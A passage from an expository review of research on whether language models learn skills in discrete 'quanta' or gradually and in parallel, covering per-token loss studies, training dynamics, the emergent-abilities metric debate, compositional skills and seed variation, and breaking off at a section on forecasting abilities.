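A defender of quanta can accept nearly all of this. A network might build a quantum gradually and get no benefit from it until it is complete. The quantum's effect on the loss would then be discrete. This would be enough for the derivation of the scaling laws by Michaud and colleagues, which depends only on whether each quantum is reducing the loss.

But this reply weakens the claim that networks learn quanta one at a time. If quanta form slowly, many can be forming at once even when their effects on the loss appear in sequence. Multitask parity would be a good test case, because measuring the relevant weights for each subtask would show whether the network makes hidden progress on a rare subtask before it has learned the common ones.

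The reply also risks making the hypothesis impossible to refute, since any skill with a sudden drop in loss could count as discrete in function. Eric Michaud acknowledged in January 2026 that the theory has no formal definition of discreteness. For one possible definition, researchers could take a trained network, multiply the weights of a candidate unit by a number m, and raise m from 0 to 1 while leaving everything else unchanged. They would record the share of the unit's total loss reduction that has returned at each value of m. The unit is discrete in function if this share rises from 10 to 90 per cent within a narrow range of m, say a tenth of the scale. It is discrete in formation if its weights cover most of the distance to their final values within a similarly small fraction of the training time. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but researchers could fix them before looking at the results.

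The two-weight skills of the multilinear model would fail the test for function, because their benefit returns gradually. Multiplying both weights by m multiplies their product by m², so with squared error, 10 per cent of the benefit returns at m = 0.23 and 90 per cent at m = 0.83. With three weights, as in Singh and colleagues' comparison, the range is still wide, from 0.37 to 0.88. The bridge analogy doesn't fit these skills, because a half-built one is already of some use. The analogy fits parity better, but the test could give a gradual curve there too, because a finished network no longer has large irrelevant weights to mask a weak signal.

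The quantization model could still hold, with a weaker claim about how quanta form, if most units in a language model gave steep curves. But if most of the curves were gentle, its first hypothesis would be wrong about how quanta function as well as how they form, even if the loss dropped suddenly.

The test requires knowing which weights make up a unit, which is difficult even in small networks. The modular addition circuit has five frequencies that do the same job in parallel, so it could count as one quantum or five. In Singh and colleagues' full network, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because the weaker heads made up for the loss. Testing only that head would suggest it hardly mattered, although it could solve 98 per cent of the examples by itself.

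## Observations of language models during training

Researchers can check whether a language model changes in steps during training by recording its loss on each token separately or by following parts of the network from one checkpoint to the next, even though ordinary text is not divided into subtasks.

### The loss on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues compared seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. All seven had trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text. The researchers measured the models' losses on about 10 million tokens held back from training.

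Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. The other losses did not form a second, unlearned group, as they would have if every prediction depended on one quantum and every quantum lowered the loss by the same amount. The near-zero losses contributed little to the average, most of which came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits, where the model had given the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024.

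This is only weak evidence against the quantization model. Some tokens, such as the name of a new character in a story, are unpredictable however much a model has learned, and some quanta may lower the loss more than others. Either would make the two groups harder to tell apart. Following a single token from one model size to the next is more informative. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several.

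### Monogenic and polygenic predictions

Michaud and colleagues explain the difference by how many quanta a prediction uses. The loss on a monogenic prediction drops once, when the model learns the one quantum it needs. A polygenic prediction uses many quanta, and its loss falls a little as the model learns each one. For example, to predict "Brussels" in an article about Belgian politics, a model might use grammar (the next word should be a noun), the topic and a stored fact, each of which narrows the candidates. The researchers treat this as a spectrum, with most tokens towards the polygenic end.

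The scaling law can still hold when predictions are polygenic, even though its derivation assumed that every prediction is monogenic. If the contributions of different quanta add up, one can regroup the average loss by quantum instead of by token. Each quantum then contributes its use frequency times its average effect, and the same power law follows. The explanation of emergent abilities is weaker if most predictions are polygenic, because a sharp jump should then be the exception even for a single token, let alone for a benchmark.

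A more serious objection is that the polygenic reading lets the theory fit any falling curve, because any such curve is a sum of steps if the steps can be small and numerous enough. Once the number of quanta per token is free to vary, a smooth curve no longer counts against the theory, even though a sharp one still counts in its favor. Sharp curves are also ambiguous because, as Minniti and colleagues point out, a sudden improvement on a task does not show whether the network acquired one computation or several partial ones together.

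Researchers could test this reading if they could identify quanta without looking at the loss curves. A quantum that helps with a thousand tokens should lower the loss on all of them at the same time. Michaud and colleagues used a model's gradients to sort its predictions into groups, many of which looked like coherent skills. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these groups roughly followed the power law the theory predicts. But Liu and colleagues object in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that such groups often do not correspond to interpretable skills. The groups also come from a single model's predictions, so they cannot show whether the loss on each group dropped all at once.

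### The seed check and the weak quanta hypothesis

Another weakness of the token curves was that they came from a single training run at each model size. Among 10 million tokens, a pattern that arises by chance in one of every 10,000 tokens will appear about a thousand times. A search of the curves for sharp drops will therefore find some, even if they would not appear in a second run.

In January 2026, Eric Michaud reported checking this with several runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, each with a different random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the initial weights. If a token depends on a single quantum, each run should end up with either the high loss or the low one. On many tokens, an apparent jump turned out to be partial progress that varied in amount from seed to seed, though on others the change stayed sharp.

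Michaud therefore proposed a "weak quanta hypothesis", that networks learn only some subtasks discretely. This fits the evidence better than the original hypothesis but predicts much less. A few sudden changes, such as the formation of induction heads, would be enough to make it true. To be useful, it would have to specify which subtasks are discrete, or how much of the total fall in loss they account for. It explains an emergent ability only if there is independent evidence that the ability depends on one of the discrete subtasks.

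### Breakthroughs beneath a smooth loss

Researchers usually look for sudden learning by choosing a skill in advance and tracking it, so they can only find sudden changes in skills they have thought to test. The best-known example apart from induction heads concerns syntax. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), Angelica Chen and colleagues studied masked language models, which fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. They found that attention patterns that follow the grammatical structure of sentences appeared during a brief drop in the loss.

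Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes without choosing the skills first. They split the loss by token, then split each token's loss by direction in parameter space. If a token benefits from two skills, and the network learns each by moving its weights in a different direction, the second split could separate two sharp drops that look like one smooth decline in the token's total loss.

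Their method is called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), and it has three steps:

1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the average loss curves most steeply. Each new direction must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.
2. For every token and every direction, estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement in that direction. If the weights move a distance m along it, the estimate is g × m + ½ × h × m², where g is the slope of the token's loss along the direction and h is an estimate of its curvature. Adding up these changes over time gives the token's "projected loss" for that direction.
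3. For each direction, group the tokens whose projected losses changed in similar ways at similar times.

The researchers discarded directions along which the average loss rose. For each remaining direction, they also discarded about half of the tokens, those whose projected loss rose.

The first test of POLCA used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer is a separate token, and some digits require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries, while POLCA found both. The table compares the methods by the share of carries in each method's purest group and by the share of groups with a "hidden breakthrough", which is a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened out.

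| Curves used for grouping | Carries in the purest group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss per token | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

The result on carrying looks robust, since even random directions came close. It is good evidence that a token's loss can combine several skills that its ordinary curve does not separate. The late breakthroughs look less robust because they almost disappear with random directions, and Kangaslahti and colleagues attribute them mostly to the choice of directions. The high-curvature directions may be the ones that matter for learning, but most of them came from checkpoints after step 1,000, which may have favoured late changes.

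The definition of a breakthrough also does little to establish that a change was abrupt. The researchers date each curve's breakthrough to its point of greatest acceleration, which even a slightly bending curve has. The 36 per cent figure is therefore evidence that many groups changed late along some direction, but not that they changed quickly.

They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of 26 directions, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its projected loss fell suddenly, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens declined smoothly. Grouping tokens by ordinary loss revealed breakthroughs only very early in training.

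This is the best evidence so far for the polygenic reading, because the components come from movement of the weights and large groups of tokens share them. Kangaslahti and colleagues go further and say that a breakthrough suggests a concept that the model "either knows" or doesn't, with little in between. That seems too strong, because the ordinary loss, which measures the model's actual performance on those tokens, improved gradually. A sharp component along one direction may also reflect the choice of coordinates, since a different set of perpendicular directions would divide the same total differently. The researchers call the best choice of directions an open question and note that one direction may mix several concepts.

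The results also do not show whether the skills were learned in sequence. The groups changed at different times, but the study does not measure how long each change took or how many were happening at once.

### Gains on some tokens, losses on others

For some of the Wikipedia groups, the loss on one fell when the loss on another rose. Along one direction, this happened between noun phrases that rename the noun before them ("Paris, the capital of France") and similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list. The falls were generally larger than the rises.

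Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found that such offsetting is widespread. They trained models of 14 to 472 million parameters and saw the improvement in average loss slow down abruptly after about 5,000 steps. To find out why, they compared the change in loss on every token between step t and step 2t, using the measure

D = 1 − |sum of all the changes| / (sum of their absolute sizes)

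D measures how far worsening on some tokens cancels improvement on others, from 0 when every token improves to 1 when the two cancel completely. During the slowdown, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which means that tokens that got worse accounted for a quarter of all the change before the slowdown and 47.5 per cent after it. The increased cancellation slowed the improvement in average loss about tenfold, while the changes on individual tokens became only about 1.5 times smaller. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning. Scaling up helps partly because larger models slow down at a lower loss, 3.16 nats for the largest of these models compared with 4.05 for the smallest.

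The quantization model does not account for this. When a network acquires a quantum, its loss decreases on the examples that use that quantum and stays the same on all others, so D would be 0 whether the network learned its quanta in sequence or in parallel.

But a high D does not necessarily mean that learning one skill damages another. Suppose that in some context the next word is A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. When a model moves from 50–50 guesses to the correct probabilities, its loss falls from 1 bit to 0.51 bits when the word is A and rises from 1 bit to 1.74 bits when the word is B. The average loss falls by 0.12 bits, but D is 0.79, although the model has learned one regularity and forgotten nothing. If it had started at 60 per cent for A, D would be 0.89. Much of language is uncertain in this way, so D should rise as a model's probabilities become more accurate. The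 opposing groups of noun phrases may have a similar explanation, since the two kinds can begin in much the same way.

The loss on a single token is an imperfect measure of a skill. It can rise while the skill improves, and it can fall because the model has become worse at a different prediction.

### Features followed across checkpoints

Researchers have also looked at the network's internal representations. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied features, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to recognizable patterns in the text. They tracked these features across 32 checkpoints each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

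Ge and colleagues used a crosscoder, a small auxiliary network that rebuilds the activity of a middle layer at all 32 checkpoints from one shared list of features, so they did not have to match up features found separately in each checkpoint. For a given piece of text, a feature is equally active in every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own vector for it. A penalty during the crosscoder's training shrinks this vector towards zero at checkpoints where the feature does not help rebuild the activity, so the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

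Some features were already present in the random initial weights and mostly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and peaked at widely varying times. Some grew slowly and others appeared abruptly. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

This looks much more like learning in parallel than in sequence. Most features started at about the same time, whereas in a strict sequence the starting points would be spread over the whole run. The features that peaked late had been growing for a long time alongside many others.

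Some kinds of features still arose before others. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for completing repeated sequences, and others that depend on a wider context, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Another language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the more complex ones tended to peak later. The correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

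*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports that features in several domains emerge at clear thresholds in training time and model size. A threshold can mark the point at which a feature becomes detectable, so the feature could still have grown gradually. How far these findings apply to quanta also depends on whether a feature counts as a quantum. A feature represents something about the text, and the network may need several features and further computation to use that information.

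### When the outputs lag behind

The common starting point near step 1,000 might have a single cause. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the last step of a language model's computation, where a matrix called the readout converts the final internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The readout also has to be learned, and until it is, the outputs may not reflect what the internal state contains.

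One example is the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". At step 1,000, the Pythia model with about a billion parameters gave "is" a higher probability than "are". When the researchers left the model's internal state unchanged but replaced its readout with the one from the end of training, "are" became more probable than "is".

They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the probe was almost perfect by step 512, when the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. A probe can pick up information that the network does not use, so this does not prove that the model had already learned agreement. But swapping readouts gave similar evidence for ordinary text. The states from step 256 predicted the next token much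 better with the readout from step 1,000 than with their own, by 1.5 nats on average across nine languages.

In the Pythia models, the readout changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600. This period includes the point when Ge and colleagues saw most features begin to form and change direction sharply. Both results may therefore reflect one reorganization of the whole network rather than thousands of skills that happened to start together.

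He and colleagues tested whether the readout's speed matters by training 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a faster readout, the outputs caught up with the internal states sooner, although the final losses were nearly the same. They ran each setting only once, and the readout makes up a far larger share of models this small than of larger ones.

In terms of the multilinear model, the readout resembles a factor that many skills share. A poor readout can limit the visible progress of all of them, and when it improves, they can appear to advance together. At least in the first one or two per cent of training, the time when an output improves is therefore a poor guide to when the network learned the underlying skill. Later in training, each checkpoint worked best with its own readout or that of a neighbouring checkpoint.

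### A shared order of tasks

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* covers a much longer stretch of training. Its main claim, which Liu and colleagues call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, is that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the tasks that combine them, even though nobody arranges the training data in that order.

Researchers tested models from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families, all of which have published checkpoints, on 91 tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, making a word plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 were composites, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters. The models generally learned copying first, then simple changes to letters and words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and the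 harder composites.

Models learned the tasks in a similar order, but the degree of similarity depended on how the researchers defined the moment of learning. The average correlation was 0.81 when they used the checkpoint at which accuracy first passed 80 per cent, but 0.50 when they used the point at which a model reached 80 per cent of its own best score on the task. For one pair of models, the second definition gave a correlation of only 0.08. The researchers suggest that relative thresholds are misleading because a weak model can reach a fraction of a low best score early on.

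The fixed threshold partly measures how difficult a task is, since a task on which a model eventually scores 82 per cent will pass the threshold late even if most of the progress came early. Tasks that a model never learned shared last place in its ranking, so two models' rankings agreed on tasks that neither had learned. The relative threshold comes closer to measuring when a skill is mostly complete, and the rankings agreed much less on that measure.

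In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a composite task no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases they learned it before one component, and in three before both. The usual order does not show that the components were prerequisites, because a composite is harder to get right. A model that gets each of two independent steps right 85 per cent of the time gets both right only 72 per cent of the time, so it would pass the 80 per cent mark on the composite later anyway.

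Models could learn skills in the same order even if they learned them all at overlapping times, so the rankings are not evidence that skills are learned in sequence. The checkpoints are also too far apart to measure the overlap directly. Liu and colleagues used about 20 per model and report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens. If the models learned all 91 tasks, an average of four or five would pass the threshold between one checkpoint and the next, and nobody could tell whether the models learned them together or one after another. The whole formation of induction heads would fit between two checkpoints.

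Another result from Liu and colleagues suggests that related tasks improve together. For each task, they computed a vector that summarizes the model's internal state when it answers correctly. Tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves. They used only this similarity and the curves of the other tasks to predict how accuracy on a left-out composite task would develop, and the predictions explained 68 to 84 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. Two tasks with the same gradual curve are partly learned at the same time, so learning within a group of related tasks was largely parallel at this resolution. Some of the similarity arises because the composites share components, such as a translation step. But when the predictions were based on simple tasks alone, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points of accuracy, so the composites also have something in common that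 the curves of the simple tasks do not capture.

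## How components combine into a sudden ability

A benchmark score can rise suddenly even if the model learned nothing suddenly. Most benchmark questions require several skills. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, a model needs to know the single-digit products, carry correctly, line up the partial results, add them, and give the answer in the expected form. The shape of the score curve therefore depends on how these skills combine, as well as on how the model learns each one.

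### Four routes to a jump

A score can jump in at least four ways:

- The model learns a single quantum on which the whole ability depends. This is the quantization model's simple explanation.
- The ability needs several components, the model already has all but one, and it then learns the last.
- Many components improve together, and success requires all of them at once.
- A gradual change looks abrupt. The metric may give no credit until performance passes a threshold, or models of the same size may succeed or fail by chance, so that a plot with one run per size shows a jump where only the odds of success had changed.

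The score curve can look the same in every case, so other evidence is needed to distinguish the cases. Researchers can test the components separately, score the same outputs on a finer scale, repeat the training run, or insert a correct version of one component, as Singh and colleagues did for parts of the induction circuit.

| Cause of the jump | Separate tests of the components | Inserting one component just before the jump | Finer scoring and repeat runs |
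|---|---|---|---|
| One quantum | One component goes from absent to present | Restores the ability | The jump remains |
| Last of several components | All but one are already reliable | Restores the ability if it is the missing one | The jump remains, but another component may come last in another run |
| Many components together | All improve, none jumps | Helps a little | Partial credit shows gradual progress |
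| Threshold in the metric | Gradual improvement | Helps a little | The jump disappears with finer scoring |
| Chance between runs | Results differ between runs of one size | Can rescue a failed run | Some runs succeed and others fail at the same size |

### Ten components

Suppose a task needs ten components, and each works on a given question with probability s, independently of the others. The model then succeeds with probability s^10.

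| Reliability of each component | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Each component's success rate improves by 19 percentage points, while the overall success rate rises by about 80 points. If a benchmark included one model with component success rates of 0.8 and the next with rates of 0.99, the ability would seem to appear between them, although no component jumped.

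If nine components are at 0.99 and the tenth is missing, the success rate is zero, and it rises to 0.91 when the model learns the tenth. The two cases can produce the same plot, but improving a single component affects them differently. With all ten components at 0.8, making one of them perfect raises the success rate only from 0.11 to 0.13. In the second case, supplying the tenth component raises the rate from 0 to 0.91, while perfecting any of the other nine leaves it at 0.

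The tenth component causes the jump, but it is not "the quantum of" the ability, because losing any of the other nine would also take the success rate back to zero. Which component comes last can differ between models. One model might learn to carry last, so its multiplication score jumps then, while a model trained on different text might learn to carry early and jump when it learns to align the partial results. The score jumps only if the model learns the last component abruptly. If that component's reliability climbs slowly from 0 to 1, the success rate climbs slowly from 0 to 0.91.

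Combining components delays an ability more than it sharpens its rise. Raising each component's success rate from 0.8 to 0.99 means eliminating 95 per cent of its errors, and the ability can rise only as fast as that happens. If all ten components follow the S-curve of the multilinear model in step, the ability takes about three-quarters as long as a single component to climb from 10 to 90 per cent. When every component succeeds half the time, the ability still succeeds only about one time in a thousand, so a benchmark shows none of the progress up to that point.

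### The dispute over metrics

When Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities in 2022, they considered whether the metric might explain them. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, LaMDA's cross-entropy loss improved with size even among models that scored close to chance. But they thought harsh scoring was at best part of the explanation, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, and three text-producing tasks showed a jump even under metrics that give partial credit.

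Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric can make an ability look sudden. They assume that the loss per token, ℓ, falls as a smooth power law with model size. The model then gets one token right with probability e^(−ℓ). If the tokens are treated as independent, it gets a whole answer of n tokens right with probability of about e^(−nℓ). This is the same kind of product as in the ten-component example, with the answer's tokens as the components.

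They tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On long answers, accuracy jumped as the models grew, but performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one has to change, add or delete to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. A model that gets each of five digits right 20 per cent of the time gets the whole number right about once in 3,000 questions, so it will usually score zero on a small test. On multiple-choice tasks, LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

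Schaeffer and his co-authors also found that more than 92 per cent of the abilities Wei had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, exact match and a right-or-wrong score for multiple choice. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks use those metrics, because if most do, most emergent abilities will appear under them whatever the cause. Their simulations weaken the point about partial credit, since two of the partial-credit metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, also changed sharply when the error per token changed only slightly. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

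The argument is strongest when the scoring method, rather than the task, requires every part of an answer to be right. A sum with four of its five digits right is closer to correct than one with none, and edit distance measures that difference. The argument is weaker for computer programs, because a program with one wrong line may not run at all. The jump in usefulness is then real, even if the model became reliable at each line gradually.

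The formula is also better at explaining why an ability appears late than why it appears suddenly. Multiplying a power law by the answer's length, n, is equivalent to making every model smaller by a fixed factor. On the usual logarithmic axis for model size, a longer answer therefore moves the accuracy curve to the right without making it steeper. Whatever the length, accuracy climbs from 10 to 90 per cent only when the loss per token falls about 22-fold. In the Pythia models, a tenfold increase in size lowered the average loss by only 17 per cent. So if accuracy on a task climbs that far within a tenfold increase in size, something specific to the task must have improved quickly, though not necessarily a single quantum.

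Schaeffer and his co-authors did not rule out emergent abilities in general. In the same paper, they called the quantization model "a very interesting hypothesis" and noted that a task might require a combination of quanta. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness as contested.

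Eric Michaud replies to the metric argument that early gains can come from mechanisms other than the one that finally solves the task, so a gradual fall in loss does not show that the model was gradually acquiring the ability. In Minniti and colleagues' composed subtask, for example, the network apparently lowered its loss by using a single bit long before it could solve the whole task. Without independent evidence of the earlier mechanism, though, this reply could explain away any smooth curve. Multiple-choice questions can provide such evidence.

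### Right and wrong options that rise together

The probability a model gives the right option equals the total probability it gives all the listed options times the right option's share of that total. Only the share affects accuracy.

Suppose a small model hasn't learned that the answer to a multiple-choice question should be one of the four options, so it gives them a total probability of 0.01 per cent, split evenly. A larger model gives them nearly 100 per cent but still splits it evenly, because it hasn't learned which is right. The probability of the right option rises from 0.0025 per cent to about 25 per cent, and the loss on it falls from 10.6 to 1.4 nats. Accuracy stays at chance because each wrong option gains just as much.

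On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that as LaMDA grew, its loss fell on both the right and wrong options, until at a certain size the two losses separated and accuracy rose. They point out that both losses can fall even when the probabilities of the listed options always add up to one, so learning the format is not the only possible explanation. Their explanation is that larger models give less extreme probabilities. For example, a model that puts 99 per cent on one of two options at random has an average loss of 2.3 nats on the right option and the same on the wrong one. A model that gives each option 50 per cent is less overconfident but no better at choosing, and its loss is 0.7 nats on both.

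Under either explanation, the early fall in loss is not partial progress towards choosing the right option, so the data support Michaud's reply for these tasks. But they don't show that the later separation was abrupt. LaMDA's larger versions were more than a factor of two apart in size, so a gradual separation could look much the same.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined the problem on a larger scale in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they calculated how closely each score correlated with training computation on every question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation for the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 on about 90 per cent of questions. For the right answer's share of the total probability given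 to the listed options, that figure was only 40 per cent, and for accuracy it was lower still.

The wrong options cause this. Their probability usually rose with the right option's, but it could vary by several orders of magnitude for any given probability of the right option. A model that gives the right option 40 per cent answers correctly if it divides the other 60 per cent evenly among three wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts all of it on one. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out these variations.

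This result qualifies the 2023 finding that the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps. Here the same score barely restored the relationship with scale, so a smoother metric can make a jump disappear without making the ability predictable.

### Composed abilities in an image model

Tracking the components of a combination in the same network helps show how the combination develops. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) does this with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. The training set contained large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles. The most distant test combination was a small blue triangle, which differs from every training combination in at least two properties.

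Three classifiers judged the shape, colour and size of each generated image, and the score was the product of their probabilities for the correct values. This score rose suddenly late in training, whereas an additive score rose steadily. Okawa and colleagues propose that emergence in large networks is partly due to the same multiplication.

However, the components did not improve together. The model produced rough shapes and sizes by the fourth epoch, but its images were still mostly red up to the tenth. It learned to use blue for the nearer test combinations at around epoch 20 and for the small blue triangle at around epoch 40. The ability therefore appeared late mainly because the model learned colour last. Colour was also not a single all-or-nothing unit, since the model could produce blue in some combinations about 20 epochs before it could in others.

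Okawa and colleagues also give a toy model of the timing. At every step, the network learns each of n components with the same small probability p, independently of the others, and never forgets it. The probability that all n are in place after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.01, there is a 50 per cent chance that one component has been learned after 69 steps, ten after 269, and a hundred after 495. The network learns the components in parallel, so even a large number of them causes only a moderate delay. By the formula of Okawa and colleagues, the climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes longer for ten components (296 steps) than for one (219). They describe the curves for larger n as much sharper, but the climb only looks sharper because it follows a long flat stretch. Each curve is an average over many runs. In any single run of the toy model, the ability appears all at once, when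 the last component is learned.

These experiments show that combination can produce a late, sudden rise, but not how often it does so in language models. Okawa and colleagues caution against applying their findings directly to large models, and a test on photographs of faces only partly reproduced the pattern. Wei and colleagues' analysis of BIG-Bench gives some reason to doubt that combination is the main cause of emergence. If it were, we would expect emergence to be most common on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. But relatively few of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, and only two of the five most emergent categories involved reasoning. This evidence is weak because most categories had fewer than twenty tasks.

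### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Most plots of ability against model size show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from 200 random seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that generalized to the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

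Training only one model at each size can make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose the chance of success is 20 per cent at the smallest size, 50 per cent at the next and 80 per cent at the largest. There is then a 64 per cent chance of seeing a clean jump from failure at the smallest size to success at the largest. Different seeds would put the jump at different sizes.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so they are not an artefact of exact-match scoring. The difference between a successful and a failed run is real, but the plot exaggerates the importance of a particular size. Successful runs did appear abruptly at a minimum of three layers or two attention heads per layer, but this was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

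This is a problem for the simplest version of the quantization model, in which a network's size determines which quanta it has. It also fits the thresholds reported in 2022. Wei and colleagues already knew of 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. The threshold sizes they reported apply to particular models and are not fixed requirements for the abilities.

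Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was one of the tasks described as emergent in 2022. Training many large models from scratch would have been too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the readout to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some of the smaller models scored near zero and others scored 25 per cent or more, while the larger models consistently scored around 25 per cent or higher.

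Guessing gives 25 per cent, so a score near zero means the model usually failed to give a valid answer. The two clusters therefore mainly separate models that had learned the answer format from models that hadn't. Every question needs this component, and learning it makes the score jump without adding knowledge of the subjects. The 80 runs also started from the same pretrained network, with only some parts reset, so they are weaker evidence about the role of chance in training than 80 complete training runs would be.

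If many components each varied slightly from run to run, the results on a continuous measure would normally spread out instead of forming two clusters. Two clusters suggest that a run either gets or misses something important, though that need not be a component. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Most of the six-layer networks applied the grammatical rule to every test sentence, and some applied the simpler rule throughout. The failed networks had learned a different solution rather than missing part of the right one.

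Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, come closest to identifying what a language model lacks just before a jump. They used ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of digits. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from seed to seed. The probability of the right digit also jumped, so the threshold for counting an answer as correct did not cause the jump in accuracy.

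The researchers then took the last checkpoint before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with those from the next checkpoint. Replacing 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, and replacing fewer recovered less. The sequence test required both a head that attends to the previous token and one that copies. The rest of what the model needed was evidently mostly in place, as with the nine components at 0.99. But the missing part was spread over several heads, so the jump did not come simply from learning one last quantum.

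Baherwani and colleagues chose these 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so 16 is not a count of the necessary components. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so several heads could have changed one after another, or gradually, between two checkpoints.

Chance can also determine which component comes last. In a synthetic task, Baherwani and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute 16 outputs, each the parity of three input bits. The outputs were equally common and nominally equally hard. The network learned individual outputs abruptly, but in a different order for each random seed. An ability that required all 16 would therefore have had a different last component from run to run.

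### What parallel learning leaves of the explanation

If a network learns many components in parallel, a sudden jump in ability does not imply that it has just learned a single quantum. The ability may appear without any particular component being learned at that moment, because the components have together become reliable enough for the improvement to show up on the benchmark. How often any one component is used is then not enough to determine when the ability appears, so the ability is harder to forecast.

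The route an ability takes also depends on how much the learning of its components overlaps. Suppose nine components are equally common, a tenth is rarer, and all ten follow independent S-curves. For the tenth to be below 10 per cent of its final strength when the others reach 99 per cent, it has to be about 3.8 times rarer than they are if every component starts at 1 per cent, or 1.6 times rarer if they start at one millionth. An ability that combines common skills with one much rarer skill will follow the rare one, and will jump if the network learns that one abruptly. The original account is then nearly right about the timing, even though it is wrong to identify the ability with one quantum. An ability that draws on several skills of similar rarity has no such deciding component, and the long tail consists mostly of skills of similar rarity.

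Abilities can still depend on identifiable parts when a network learns those parts in parallel. Researchers can test the parts separately, insert them into an earlier checkpoint, or remove them and see whether the ability fails. The parts need not be quanta, since partly learned components combine in the same way. Some abilities may still depend on one quantum, but to show this, researchers would have to identify any other necessary components and check how reliable they were before the score rose.

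## Attempts to predict abilities before they appear

If a sudden ability depends on one quantum that the network learns abruptly, smaller models should show no trace of it, and forecasters mainly need to estimate how common the quantum is in the training data. If the ability depends on many components that improve gradually and in parallel, a sensitive enough measurement should detect partial progress well before a benchmark does. A forecast is a stricter test than an explanation after the fact because nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

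### Forecasting from use frequency

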